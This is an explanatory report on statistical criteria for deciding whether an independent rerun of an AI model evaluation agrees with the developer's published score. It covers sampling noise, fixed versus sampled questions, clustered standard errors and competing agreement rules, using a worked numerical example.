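# Statistical criteria for judging whether an independent rerun of an AI evaluation agrees with the reported score

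## Why two honest runs of the same test give different scores

AI developers test their models before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into software or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and developers use those scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. Because the developer has a stake in the result, outsiders sometimes rerun a test to see whether they get the same score.

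In this report, the *reported score* is the average result the developer published for a test. A *rerun* is a second run of the same test on the same model by a person or organization other than the developer, called the *checker*. A *question* is one item or task in the test, whether a multiple-choice item or a hacking task that takes several hours. The *gap* is the rerun score minus the reported score, in percentage points.

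The gap between two runs' scores is almost never zero, so a checker needs a rule for how large it may be. Existing guidance doesn't give one. Government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises checking that results are "broadly consistent with developer-reported scores" and investigating "substantial discrepancies", but attaches no number to either phrase. Developers judge by eye too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores from an old and a new version of a virology test. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and 0.55, so the two versions rank the models in opposite orders. Anthropic considered these deviations not meaningful for the capability in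 question. That may well be right, but a reader can't tell how large a deviation the company would have considered meaningful.

What follows assumes that the model, questions, instructions and scoring are meant to be the same in both runs. Sometimes they differ anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected several health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because the earlier runs were misconfigured. Such errors and mismatches need separate treatment, but two runs will differ even without them.

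### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a component called the decoder usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the decoder uses a pseudo-random number generator, so anyone who fixed the generator's state, the model, its input and the numerical environment would get the same answer. A checker who reaches a commercial model over the internet has very little control over these conditions.

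A setting called temperature controls how readily the decoder picks tokens other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, but some randomness remains because computers round numbers. With rounding, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine processes together.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how small numerical differences between runs can change a model's answer. In one example, the model's next word was likely to be either "know" or "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two answers diverged from that word on. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number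 format, one seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On the MATH500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. The mechanism is general, but the nine-point figure can't be assumed to hold for a large commercial model.

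Rounding matters most when the model gives substantial probability to more than one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across processors and batch sizes, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible variation for those near 0 or 1.

Runs can diverge in more ways when the model is an agent, meaning it uses software tools over many steps. A different token can change a command, and the model then chooses its next step based on a different result. Hydari and Iqbal add sources of variation outside the model, such as a live web page that has changed or a tool that times out. A later section covers measurements of how much agents' scores vary in practice and how many attempts a checker needs.

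Lowering the temperature makes scores vary less between runs, but it is a poor remedy because it changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, supposes a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions, giving an average score of two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below, so the average rises to three quarters.

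### How large the tests are

A score is an average, so chance affects it less as more results go into it. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have few questions, because experts have to write many of them by hand and a single attempt can take hours. ExploitGym, a hacking test in Anthropic's card, allows up to six hours per attempt. Outside evaluators use similar numbers of questions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 hacking challenges in the company's own set.

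| Test (2026) | What the model has to do | Size | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | Plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish | 2 tasks | Anthropic |
| DNA synthesis screening | Design DNA fragments that evade suppliers' checks | 10 pathogens | Anthropic |
| RNA design | Model and design RNA sequences from limited data | 1 task, 8 attempts | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 41 flaws, 5 attempts each in two modes (410 runs) | Anthropic |
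| Firefox 147 | Turn browser crashes into working exploits | 50 crash categories, 5 attempts each (250 runs) | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 869 flaws | Anthropic |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that reward hands-on experience | 60 questions | OpenAI |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Find errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 questions | OpenAI |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols | 156 questions on 52 protocols | OpenAI |
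| Virology troubleshooting | Diagnose failed experiments, some with images | 322 questions | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software systems | 226 challenges | Irregular |

The size of a run depends on the number of questions, n, and the number of times the model attempts each one, K, also called the number of repeated samples. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several attempts per question, balanced against the budget, and Anthropic's hacking tests often use five. OpenAI's published virology score, 55.78%, also looks like an average over repeated attempts. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so a single pass through 322 questions could give 55.59% or 55.90% but nothing in between.

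### A score as true rate plus noise

Miller splits the result on each question into two parts:

result on question i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the model's true success rate on question i. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes it as the model's average score over endless attempts at the question. The other part, ε_i, is *sampling noise*, the variation that arises because the model answers the same question differently on different attempts. If the true rate is 0.3, a correct attempt scores 1 and has noise of +0.7, and a wrong one scores 0 and has noise of −0.3. Correct attempts happen 30% of the time, so the noise averages out to zero in the long run, but not over five attempts.

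When a developer and a checker run the same questions on the same model, each x_i is the same for both and only the noise differs.

reported score = average of the x_i + average of the developer's noise

rerun score = average of the x_i + average of the checker's noise

Subtracting one line from the other removes the true rates. What remains is the checker's average noise minus the developer's, and that is the whole reason why two honest runs differ. If the checker had in fact received a different model, or the developer had misstated the result, the average true rates would differ as well:

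observed gap = true gap + difference in noise

The checker sees only the left-hand side and wants to know about the true gap.

### The worked example and the vocabulary

This report uses one example throughout, a fictional test with invented numbers. The test has n = 40 questions, and the developer and the checker each let the model attempt every question K = 5 times, so each run contains 200 attempts. The developer reports 60 correct attempts (30%) and the checker finds 76 (38%), a gap of +8 points. The average within-question variance, explained below, is 0.12 in both runs.

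The *average* is the sum of the results divided by their number: 60/200 = 0.30.

The *variance* of a set of results is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If the model gets a question right at rate x, the variance between attempts at that question is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 when x is 0.5, 0.09 when x is 0.1, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The average of this variance over all the questions is called the average within-question variance, written σ². If all 40 questions had a true rate of 30%, σ² would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The lower value of 0.12 means that the questions differ in difficulty. The model solves some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever, and those questions contribute little noise.

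On the Firefox test in Anthropic's card, Claude Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, so its average within-question variance can be at most about 0.02. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250, so its variance could be as high as 0.25. A checker who reran the test on both models would have to allow for much more noise in Opus 5's score.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, from the sources of chance taken into account. Counting sampling noise alone, the standard error of one run's score is

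SE = √(σ² / (n × K)) = √(0.12 / 200) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4 percentage points for each side of the example. Halving it would take four times as many attempts. This figure ignores a further source of chance, the fact that the test holds only some of the questions it could have held, and whether a checker should count that source is a dispute of its own.

A *95% interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it:

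estimate ± 1.96 × SE

If many checkers each repeated the test and drew such an interval around their own score, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The multiplier comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which describes averages of many results well but is less accurate for averages of only a few.

A *p-value* starts from the supposition that the true gap is zero. It is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction:

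p = Pr(|gap| ≥ |observed gap|, if the true gap is 0)

By convention, researchers report a difference when p is below 0.05. If the gap between the scores is normally distributed, this happens when the gap exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. The gap's standard error is larger than that of either score because both runs contribute noise. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the true gap is zero, so it cannot be the probability that the true gap is zero, and a p-value of 0.30 does not mean there is a 30% chance that the two runs agree.

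*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a stated size δ:

power = Pr(p < 0.05, if the true gap is δ)

The customary target for power is 80%, and the smallest true gap that a design detects with that power is about 2.8 standard errors of the gap. (For tests meant to establish agreement, power is the probability of establishing it when it is real.) In an example by Miller, detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 969 questions, more than any test in the table has. That figure does not transfer directly to reruns, because different questions are hard for different models, whereas a model rerun on the same questions has the same true success rate on each question both times.

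### Three things that "agree" can mean

One way to judge whether the checker's 38% agrees with the developer's 30% is to use a *difference test*, which shows whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. The scores count as agreeing unless the gap is that large, so a checker who makes very few attempts will seldom find a disagreement, even when there is a real one.

A more demanding reader wants evidence that the gap is small. The two sides must first agree on a *tolerance*, the largest true gap that still counts as agreement. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data show that the true gap is smaller than that. Because the data must establish agreement, a short, noisy rerun will usually fail the test even when nothing is wrong. A very long rerun may detect a gap of half a point and still pass, because the data also show that the gap is well within the tolerance.

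A regulator may care about neither and ask only whether both runs support the same safety conclusion. That depends on where the scores lie relative to a threshold. Anthropic reports 0.81 on one of its two long-form virology tasks, where any score above 0.80 counts as notable. A rerun that scored 0.79 would change that label, though the company's overall judgement rests on many tests. OpenAI reports 55.78% on its virology troubleshooting test, against a threshold of 31%, so a rerun eight points lower would not change the conclusion.

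## Which variation counts: fixed questions, sampled questions and grouped questions

To judge whether two scores agree, a checker needs a standard error for the gap between them. Competent statisticians can get very different standard errors from the same results, depending on how they treat the questions. In the worked example, treating the 40 questions as fixed gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the eight-point gap is 2.3 standard errors. Treating each run's questions as a separate random draw from a larger pool gives about 8 points, so the gap is only 1.0 standard error. By the usual convention, the gap counts as a real difference only if the questions are treated as fixed.

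### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things that a test score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, as in "the model solves 30% of these 40 questions". *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those in the test, as in "the model solves 30% of problems of this kind".

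Anyone who makes the broader claim has to allow for *question-selection variation*, since another 40 questions might have been easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this "data noise" and uses "prediction noise" for what the previous section called sampling noise.

Keller and colleagues ran 22 leading commercial models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method calculates the interval from the standard deviation of the results across questions, divided by √n. This interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Results differ between questions partly because some questions are harder than others.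 Variation in difficulty matters if the test could have included other questions, but it adds no uncertainty about the model's average on the questions the test does include.

The report also recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how able each AI system is. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also separates the variation between questions from the variation within them. In NIST's example, a set of the tested AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is valid). On any single question, the models answered more consistently in the table task than in the fallacies task. A rerun of the fallacies task would therefore be noisier than an equally long rerun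 of the table task, even though the average score is the same.

### The fixed-question standard error

Call the developer's run A and the checker's run B. Squaring the standard error of one run's score gives its variance, which for run A is σ²_A / (n × K_A). Averaging K_A attempts at each question divides the noise variance by K_A, and averaging over n questions divides it by n. Run B has the same formula with its own values. The two runs are independent, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, and the standard error is its square root:

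SE_fixed = √((σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

The true success rates don't appear, because they cancel in the gap. In the worked example,

SE_fixed = √((0.12/5 + 0.12/5) / 40) = √0.0012 ≈ 0.035

The gap of 8 points is 2.3 times this, which gives a p-value of about 0.02.

The checker has to estimate σ² from repeated attempts, and the obvious estimate is biased when K is small. If the model gets a question right once in five attempts, that estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This is too low on average, because the five results lie closer to their own mean than to the true rate. Multiplying by K/(K − 1), here 5/4, corrects it to 0.20. The checker then averages the corrected values over all the questions. Wang warns that adding questions doesn't remove the error if the checker skips the correction, since every question's estimate is biased in the same direction. In the worked example, the uncorrected average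 would be 0.096 instead of 0.12, and the standard error would be 3.1 points. With only one attempt per question, the checker can't estimate σ² this way.

The variation among total scores from five runs of the whole test estimates the same quantity as the question-by-question method, but much less precisely. Wang simulated 100 questions with five attempts each and found that the variance of the estimate from totals was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate. The estimate from totals uses only five numbers, while the question-by-question method uses the spread of attempts within each of the 100 questions.

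### Treating the questions as a sample

Now suppose that the developer and the checker had each drawn 40 questions at random from a large pool. The true rates in the two runs would no longer cancel, and the spread of those rates, Var(x), would add to the noise:

SE_sampled = √((Var(x_A) + σ²_A/K_A + Var(x_B) + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

With right-or-wrong scoring, the total variance of single attempts is s(1 − s), where s is the score. For the developer this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Variation within questions accounts for 0.12 of it, so differences in difficulty account for the other 0.09. The same subtraction for the checker gives 0.236 − 0.12 = 0.116. Then

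SE_sampled = √((0.09 + 0.024 + 0.116 + 0.024) / 40) ≈ 0.080

Under the usual method, the developer would report a standard error of 5.3 points and the checker would report 5.9. Combining these as √(5.3² + 5.9²) gives the same answer. Miller gives this formula for comparing two models whose scores come from separate reports. It works even when the reports used different random subsets of a test.

### Why the same questions call for the smaller figure

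Wang argues that evaluators shouldn't normally ignore the variation that comes from which questions were selected. They can safely ignore it when only those specific questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published question list, but most AI tests are meant to measure an underlying ability. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeating the test would never change the result, but the result would still be poor evidence that B is better. If each model has an even chance of knowing the answer to a random question, its scores on different sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead could easily be luck.

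Wang also imagines two models, A and B, that have each memorized a random half of a test's answers and know nothing else. If B happens to have memorized slightly more answers, it will consistently beat A, and no number of reruns will show that the two are equally incapable. For reasons like this, Wang says it is incorrect to base a confidence interval for a model's score on sampling noise alone.

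These arguments are persuasive for comparing two models or estimating one model's capability. They don't apply to rerunning one model on the same questions, because any luck in the choice of those 40 questions is the same in both runs.

The algebra gives the same result even for someone who insists on treating the questions as a sample. Miller's general expression for the variance of the gap, which he also uses to work out how many questions a comparison needs, is

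(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n, where ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two sets of true rates rise and fall together across questions. When A and B are the same model, the two sets are identical, so Cov(x_A, x_B) equals Var(x), ω² is zero, and only the fixed-question formula remains. Wang derives the same result for a model compared with itself, where the question-selection part vanishes and twice the sampling variance remains. The 8-point figure ignores the fact that both runs used the same sample of questions, so using it for a same-question rerun is a mistake rather than a cautious choice.

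Wang's measurements suggest how much this matters in practice. The figures below, from the companion website, also called *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), are typical standard errors in percentage points for two tests of fixing bugs in real software.

| Test | Questions | One model's score | Part from question selection | Gap between two models on the same questions | Part from question selection |
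|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Because standard errors combine by their squares, question selection makes up about two thirds of the variance of a single score on SWE-bench Verified but only about 1% of the variance of a gap between two models. A share that small is possible only if the paired models found nearly the same questions hard. The share can be larger for less similar models. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 attempts per question, the standard error from sampling noise was about twice the one from question selection. When a model is compared with itself, question selection contributes nothing to the variance of the gap.

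The split also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question selection accounted for most of the variation at a temperature of 0.2 and sampling noise accounted for most of it at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. A checker therefore can't use a value of σ² from a run at a different temperature.

A wide standard error guards against false discoveries in most research, but in a rerun, using the larger standard error makes disagreement harder to detect, which favours the developer. If the worked example were a test of a dangerous capability, the developer would have published a score eight points lower than the checker's, and with a standard error of 8 points, that gap would not count as disagreement.

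The larger figure is right if the checker writes new questions or draws a separate set from the same pool, because the runs then also differ by chance in which questions they use. Rerunning only half of the test is an intermediate case. If the checker picks 20 of the 40 questions at random and compares the result with the published average for all 40, the standard error is about 7 points. If the developer also supplies its results for those 20 questions, the checker can compare the two runs on the same questions, and the standard error falls to about 5 points.

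The choice also affects how many times it is worth running each question. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, choose K, the number of attempts per question. They run 100 questions ten times each, estimate the variation within and between questions, and raise K until σ²/K is much smaller than Var(x). Further attempts then hardly improve an estimate of generalized accuracy, but they still make a comparison on the same questions more precise, because Var(x) does not contribute to its standard error. If both runs in the worked example went from 5 attempts per question to 20, the sampled-question standard error would fall only from 8.0 to 7.4 points, while the fixed-question standard error would halve to 1.7.

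### Comparing the runs question by question

If the checker has the developer's result on every question, a paired comparison is possible. The checker subtracts the reported result from the rerun result on each question, giving differences d_1 to d_n, and applies the usual formula to those:

SE_paired = √(Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n)

Here d̄ is the average difference, which equals the gap. Pairing helps even when the two models differ. Wang considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, the difference between their scores has to be about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level. With pairing and enough attempts to average out most of the sampling noise, a difference of 2 to 4 points is significant.

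For a rerun of an unchanged model, the paired and fixed-question standard errors should be about the same, 3.5 points in the worked example. If the paired standard error is clearly larger, the model's true rate has probably changed by different amounts on different questions. For example, if a change in the instructions raised the true rate by 20 points on half of the questions and lowered it by 20 points on the other half, the two overall scores would differ only by noise. But the paired standard error would rise to about 4.7 points, and the question-by-question differences would show that the two runs tested the model differently.

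A checker who suspects that the public is getting a weaker model than the one the developer tested can use the fixed-question standard error to test whether the public model does worse on these 40 questions. Testing whether it is worse at problems of this kind requires the paired standard error, which accounts for how consistent the change is across questions.

### Questions that come in groups

Many tests have several questions about the same material. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about that passage wrong, so five such questions tell the evaluator less than five unrelated ones. A clustered standard error allows for results that rise and fall together within a group. Miller brought the method to AI evaluation from the social sciences, with this formula for the score of a single run:

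SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the result on question i and s̄ is the average result. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions within the same group. When both questions in a pair score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If results within groups are unrelated, these products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If results within each group are identical, each group counts as one question.

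Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, both with and without adjusting for grouped questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the adjusted to the unadjusted standard error gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative.

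| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

These ratios apply to a single score as an estimate of generalized accuracy, so a test's resemblance to DROP is not enough reason to triple the standard error of the gap between two scores.

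Repeated attempts at the same question form a group, and this grouping matters in every rerun. Forty questions with five attempts each produce 200 results, but five attempts at the same hard question are likely to fail together. Miller warns against calculating a standard error as if all the attempts were independent. *scBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on the analysis of gene activity in single cells, avoids this by averaging three runs on each of its 394 tasks and calculating the interval from the 394 averages. That interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so a checker who reran the same tasks would need the variation within each task instead.

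Pooling all the attempts gives the wrong answer whichever way the checker views the questions. It includes differences in difficulty, which a fixed-question calculation should leave out, but it divides them by 200 attempts when there are only 40 questions. In the worked example, the result lies between the other two:

| How the checker treats the results | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
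|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fixed questions | 3.5 points | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 200 independent attempts per run | 4.7 points | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Two separate samples of 40 questions | 8.0 points | 1.0 | 0.31 |

Like DROP, OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench groups its questions, with several on each laboratory protocol. If one protocol is hard for the model, the model's true success rate will be low on every question about it, but equally low in the rerun. This shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't require clustering by protocol.

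Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* against clustering just to be safe. In their view, the decision depends on how the researcher collected the data, and checking whether clustering changes the standard error is not enough to settle it. Clustering is appropriate if the researcher sampled whole groups from a larger population of groups, or applied a treatment to whole groups at a time. Otherwise it can make standard errors far too large.

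They show this with a simulated population of ten million units in 100 groups. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They assigned the treatment at random to individual units and drew a random 1% sample from the whole population. In one sample, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were much too wide. The sample included all 100 groups, so chance played no part in which groups it contained. The same is true of a rerun that covers every protocol in the original test. In a rerun, the "treatment" is having the checker run a question instead of the developer, and both of them run every question.

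Clustering does matter when something in one run affects a whole group of questions. Suppose the 40 questions form eight groups of five, and the checker runs each group as a batch on its own machine. An overloaded machine may cause time-outs throughout its batch. If machine conditions shift each batch's success rate with a standard deviation of 10 points, they add 0.01/8 to the variance of the gap. The standard error rises from 3.5 to about 5 points, so the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. The fixed-question formula omits this extra variance because it treats noise as independent across questions.

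Miller's paired version of the clustered formula picks it up. The checker adds up the deviations d_i − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares:

SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups (Σ within group (d_i − d̄))²)

With as few as eight groups this estimate is itself unreliable, a problem that the section on small tests takes up.

If a lasting fault affects one group of questions, the checker should fix it and run that group again, since no choice of standard error can repair the comparison. Suppose the checker accidentally left a file with the solutions where the model could read it, but only for one group of five questions. If the model's success rate on those questions rose from 36% to 100%, that alone would raise the average over all 40 questions by 8 points, which is the entire gap. The fixed-question calculation would correctly show a real difference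 between the runs. The paired clustered standard error would be about 8 points, correctly reflecting that the gap comes from a single group.

### What a checker can work out from a published average

Developers often publish little more than an average score, but models can still be compared with an unpaired test. Chandrahas (2026) does this in *evalci*, which describes a software library for comparing test results. The Llama 3 report gives only the averages of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. For each model, Chandrahas generated a list of right and wrong answers that matched its average, then ran an unpaired test on all 36 pairs of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas points out that a paired test on the real answers could only have reduced the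 number of non-significant gaps, because the same questions tend to be hard for every model.

A checker can do better than this in a rerun, because both runs are supposed to use the same model. If they do, σ² is the same in both, so the checker can estimate it from the rerun and use it for the developer's run too. The checker also needs to know n and K_A. If the developer doesn't say how often the model attempted each question, the safe assumption is one attempt. In the worked example, that assumption would raise the standard error to √((0.12 + 0.024)/40), or 6.0 points, and the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors.

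If the checker also made just one attempt per question, σ² has to be estimated with a general rule. It can't be larger than s(1 − s), the total variance of single attempts. Wang finds that about half of this is a good approximation on many tests, because models tend to solve most questions either nearly always or hardly ever. The approximation fails on multiple-choice tests where the model is close to guessing, because its chance of success is then about the same on every question and σ² is close to s(1 − s).

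| What the checker knows about the developer's run | Value used for σ² | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average and n; K unknown, so taken as 1 | 0.12, from the rerun | 6.0 points | 1.3 |
| Average, n and K | s(1 − s), the upper limit | 4.7 points | 1.7 |
| Average, n and K | s(1 − s)/2, Wang's approximation | 3.3 points | 2.4 |
| Average, n and K | 0.12, from the rerun | 3.5 points | 2.3 |
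| Result of every attempt | 0.12, measured in each run | 3.5 points | 2.3 |

A published standard error can also help, though not if the checker plugs it straight into the comparison. If the developer used the usual method, it reports 5.3 points, which includes question-selection variation. With right-or-wrong scoring and at least two attempts per question, the checker can remove that part:

σ² ≈ (s(1 − s) − n × SE²) × K/(K − 1) = (0.21 − 40 × 0.053²) × 5/4 ≈ 0.12

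The checker can calculate the developer's share of the noise from four published numbers (the average, n, K and the standard error) without assuming that the model is the same. A paired comparison also needs the developer's result on each question. Without those results, the checker can't tell whether an eight-point gap comes from small changes across the whole test or from five questions whose solutions were left visible.

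## Agreement as no detected difference

Once a checker has a standard error for the gap, the simplest way to judge agreement is to test for a difference. The checker accepts the reported score unless the test detects one.

There is a good case for this view. The checker doesn't have to decide how large a gap matters, so they don't need to negotiate a tolerance with the developer and can't be suspected of choosing one after seeing the scores. The method also limits false accusations. Publicly rejecting a developer's score is a serious charge, and a checker who uses a 5% test will make it in only one of every twenty reruns where the true gap is zero. The test is also easy to apply because it needs only two scores and their standard errors, and it works even on a score that a developer published long ago without agreeing to a rerun.

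People apply the idea in at least four ways, though, and only two of the four always give the same verdict.

### Four versions of the rule

Let A be the reported score and B the rerun score, with standard errors SE_A and SE_B. Both include only noise from sampling the model's answers, because both runs use the same questions.

Under the containment rule, the checker draws a 95% interval around the rerun score and looks for the reported score inside it. The scores agree if

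|B − A| ≤ 1.96 × SE_B

Under the overlap rule, the checker draws a 95% interval around each score, and the scores agree if the two intervals share any value:

|B − A| ≤ 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

The third option is a prediction interval, the range around the reported score in which 95% of honest reruns should land. Its width has to allow for noise in both runs:

|B − A| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, used this formula to judge repeated psychology experiments, with correlations in place of test scores.

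Cochran's Q test comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies. The checker first calculates m, an average of the two scores that gives each a weight of 1/SE², and then measures how far the scores lie from it:

Q = (A − m)²/SE_A² + (B − m)²/SE_B²

With two runs this simplifies to (B − A)²/(SE_A² + SE_B²), and the scores disagree if Q exceeds 3.84. Since 3.84 is 1.96 squared, the Q test and the prediction interval always give the same verdict on a single pair. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, point this out and add a result in the method's favour. If the statistical assumptions hold, no other unbiased test of the same hypothesis has more power. (A test is unbiased if it is never less likely to detect a real gap than to raise a false alarm.)

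In the worked example, each score has a standard error of 2.4 points. The rerun's interval runs from 33.2% to 42.8%, which excludes the reported 30%, so the scores disagree under the containment rule. The developer's interval runs from 25.2% to 34.8%. The two intervals overlap between 33.2% and 34.8%, so the scores agree under the overlap rule. The prediction interval runs from 23.2% to 36.8%, which excludes the rerun's 38%, so the scores disagree under that criterion. They also disagree under the Q criterion, where Q is 0.08²/0.0012, or 5.3.

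The rules set different cut-offs for the gap between the two scores. When both runs are equally noisy, the standard error of the gap is √2, or about 1.41, times the standard error of one score. The containment rule's cut-off of 1.96 standard errors of one score is only 1.39 standard errors of the gap, and chance produces a larger gap in 17% of honest reruns. The overlap rule's cut-off is 3.92 standard errors of one score, or 2.77 of the gap, which chance exceeds in only 0.6% of honest reruns. The prediction interval's cut-off is 1.96 standard errors of the gap, which gives the intended rate of 5%.

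| Rule | Largest gap that counts as agreement | Honest reruns flagged | Smallest detectable gap | Verdict on the 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 4.8 points | 17% | 7.7 points | Disagree |
| Prediction interval or Q test | 6.8 points | 5% | 9.7 points | Disagree |
| Overlap | 9.6 points | 0.6% | 12.5 points | Agree |

The overlap rule is intuitive on a chart with error bars, and researchers use it. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* counted a medical finding as replicated only if the 95% intervals overlapped and the effect was statistically significant in the same direction. For a rerun, the rule is very lenient to the developer. A checker who wants readers to judge agreement by eye could instead draw 83% intervals, which extend 1.39 standard errors to each side. If the two runs are equally noisy, these intervals stop overlapping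 at exactly the gap between scores where the rerun falls outside the prediction interval.

### When one run is longer than the other

The 17% and 0.6% figures apply only when the two runs are equally noisy. The table shows how often each rule flags an honest rerun when the developer in the worked example still makes five attempts per question but the checker makes more or fewer. It also includes the reverse of the containment rule, in which the checker tests whether the rerun score falls inside the developer's interval.

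| Rule | 1 attempt per question in the rerun | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score inside the rerun's interval | 7% | 17% | 38% | 100% |
| Rerun score inside the developer's interval | 42% | 17% | 8% | 5% |
| Overlapping intervals | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Prediction interval or Q test | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The containment rule gets worse as the rerun gets longer, because it ignores the noise in the reported score. A very long rerun has a very narrow interval around the true rate, and the developer's score, which still contains the noise of its own 200 attempts, will almost never fall inside it. Only the prediction interval and the Q test keep the false-alarm rate at 5% regardless of the length of either run.

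The choice of interval also greatly affects the rate of agreement in real data. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers and compared the sizes of 97 effects that the original papers had reported as positive. The original effect lay inside the replication's 95% interval in 18% of cases. The replication effect lay inside the original's interval in 43% and inside the prediction interval in 58%. The first criterion was the hardest to pass because the replications usually had larger samples and so narrower intervals.

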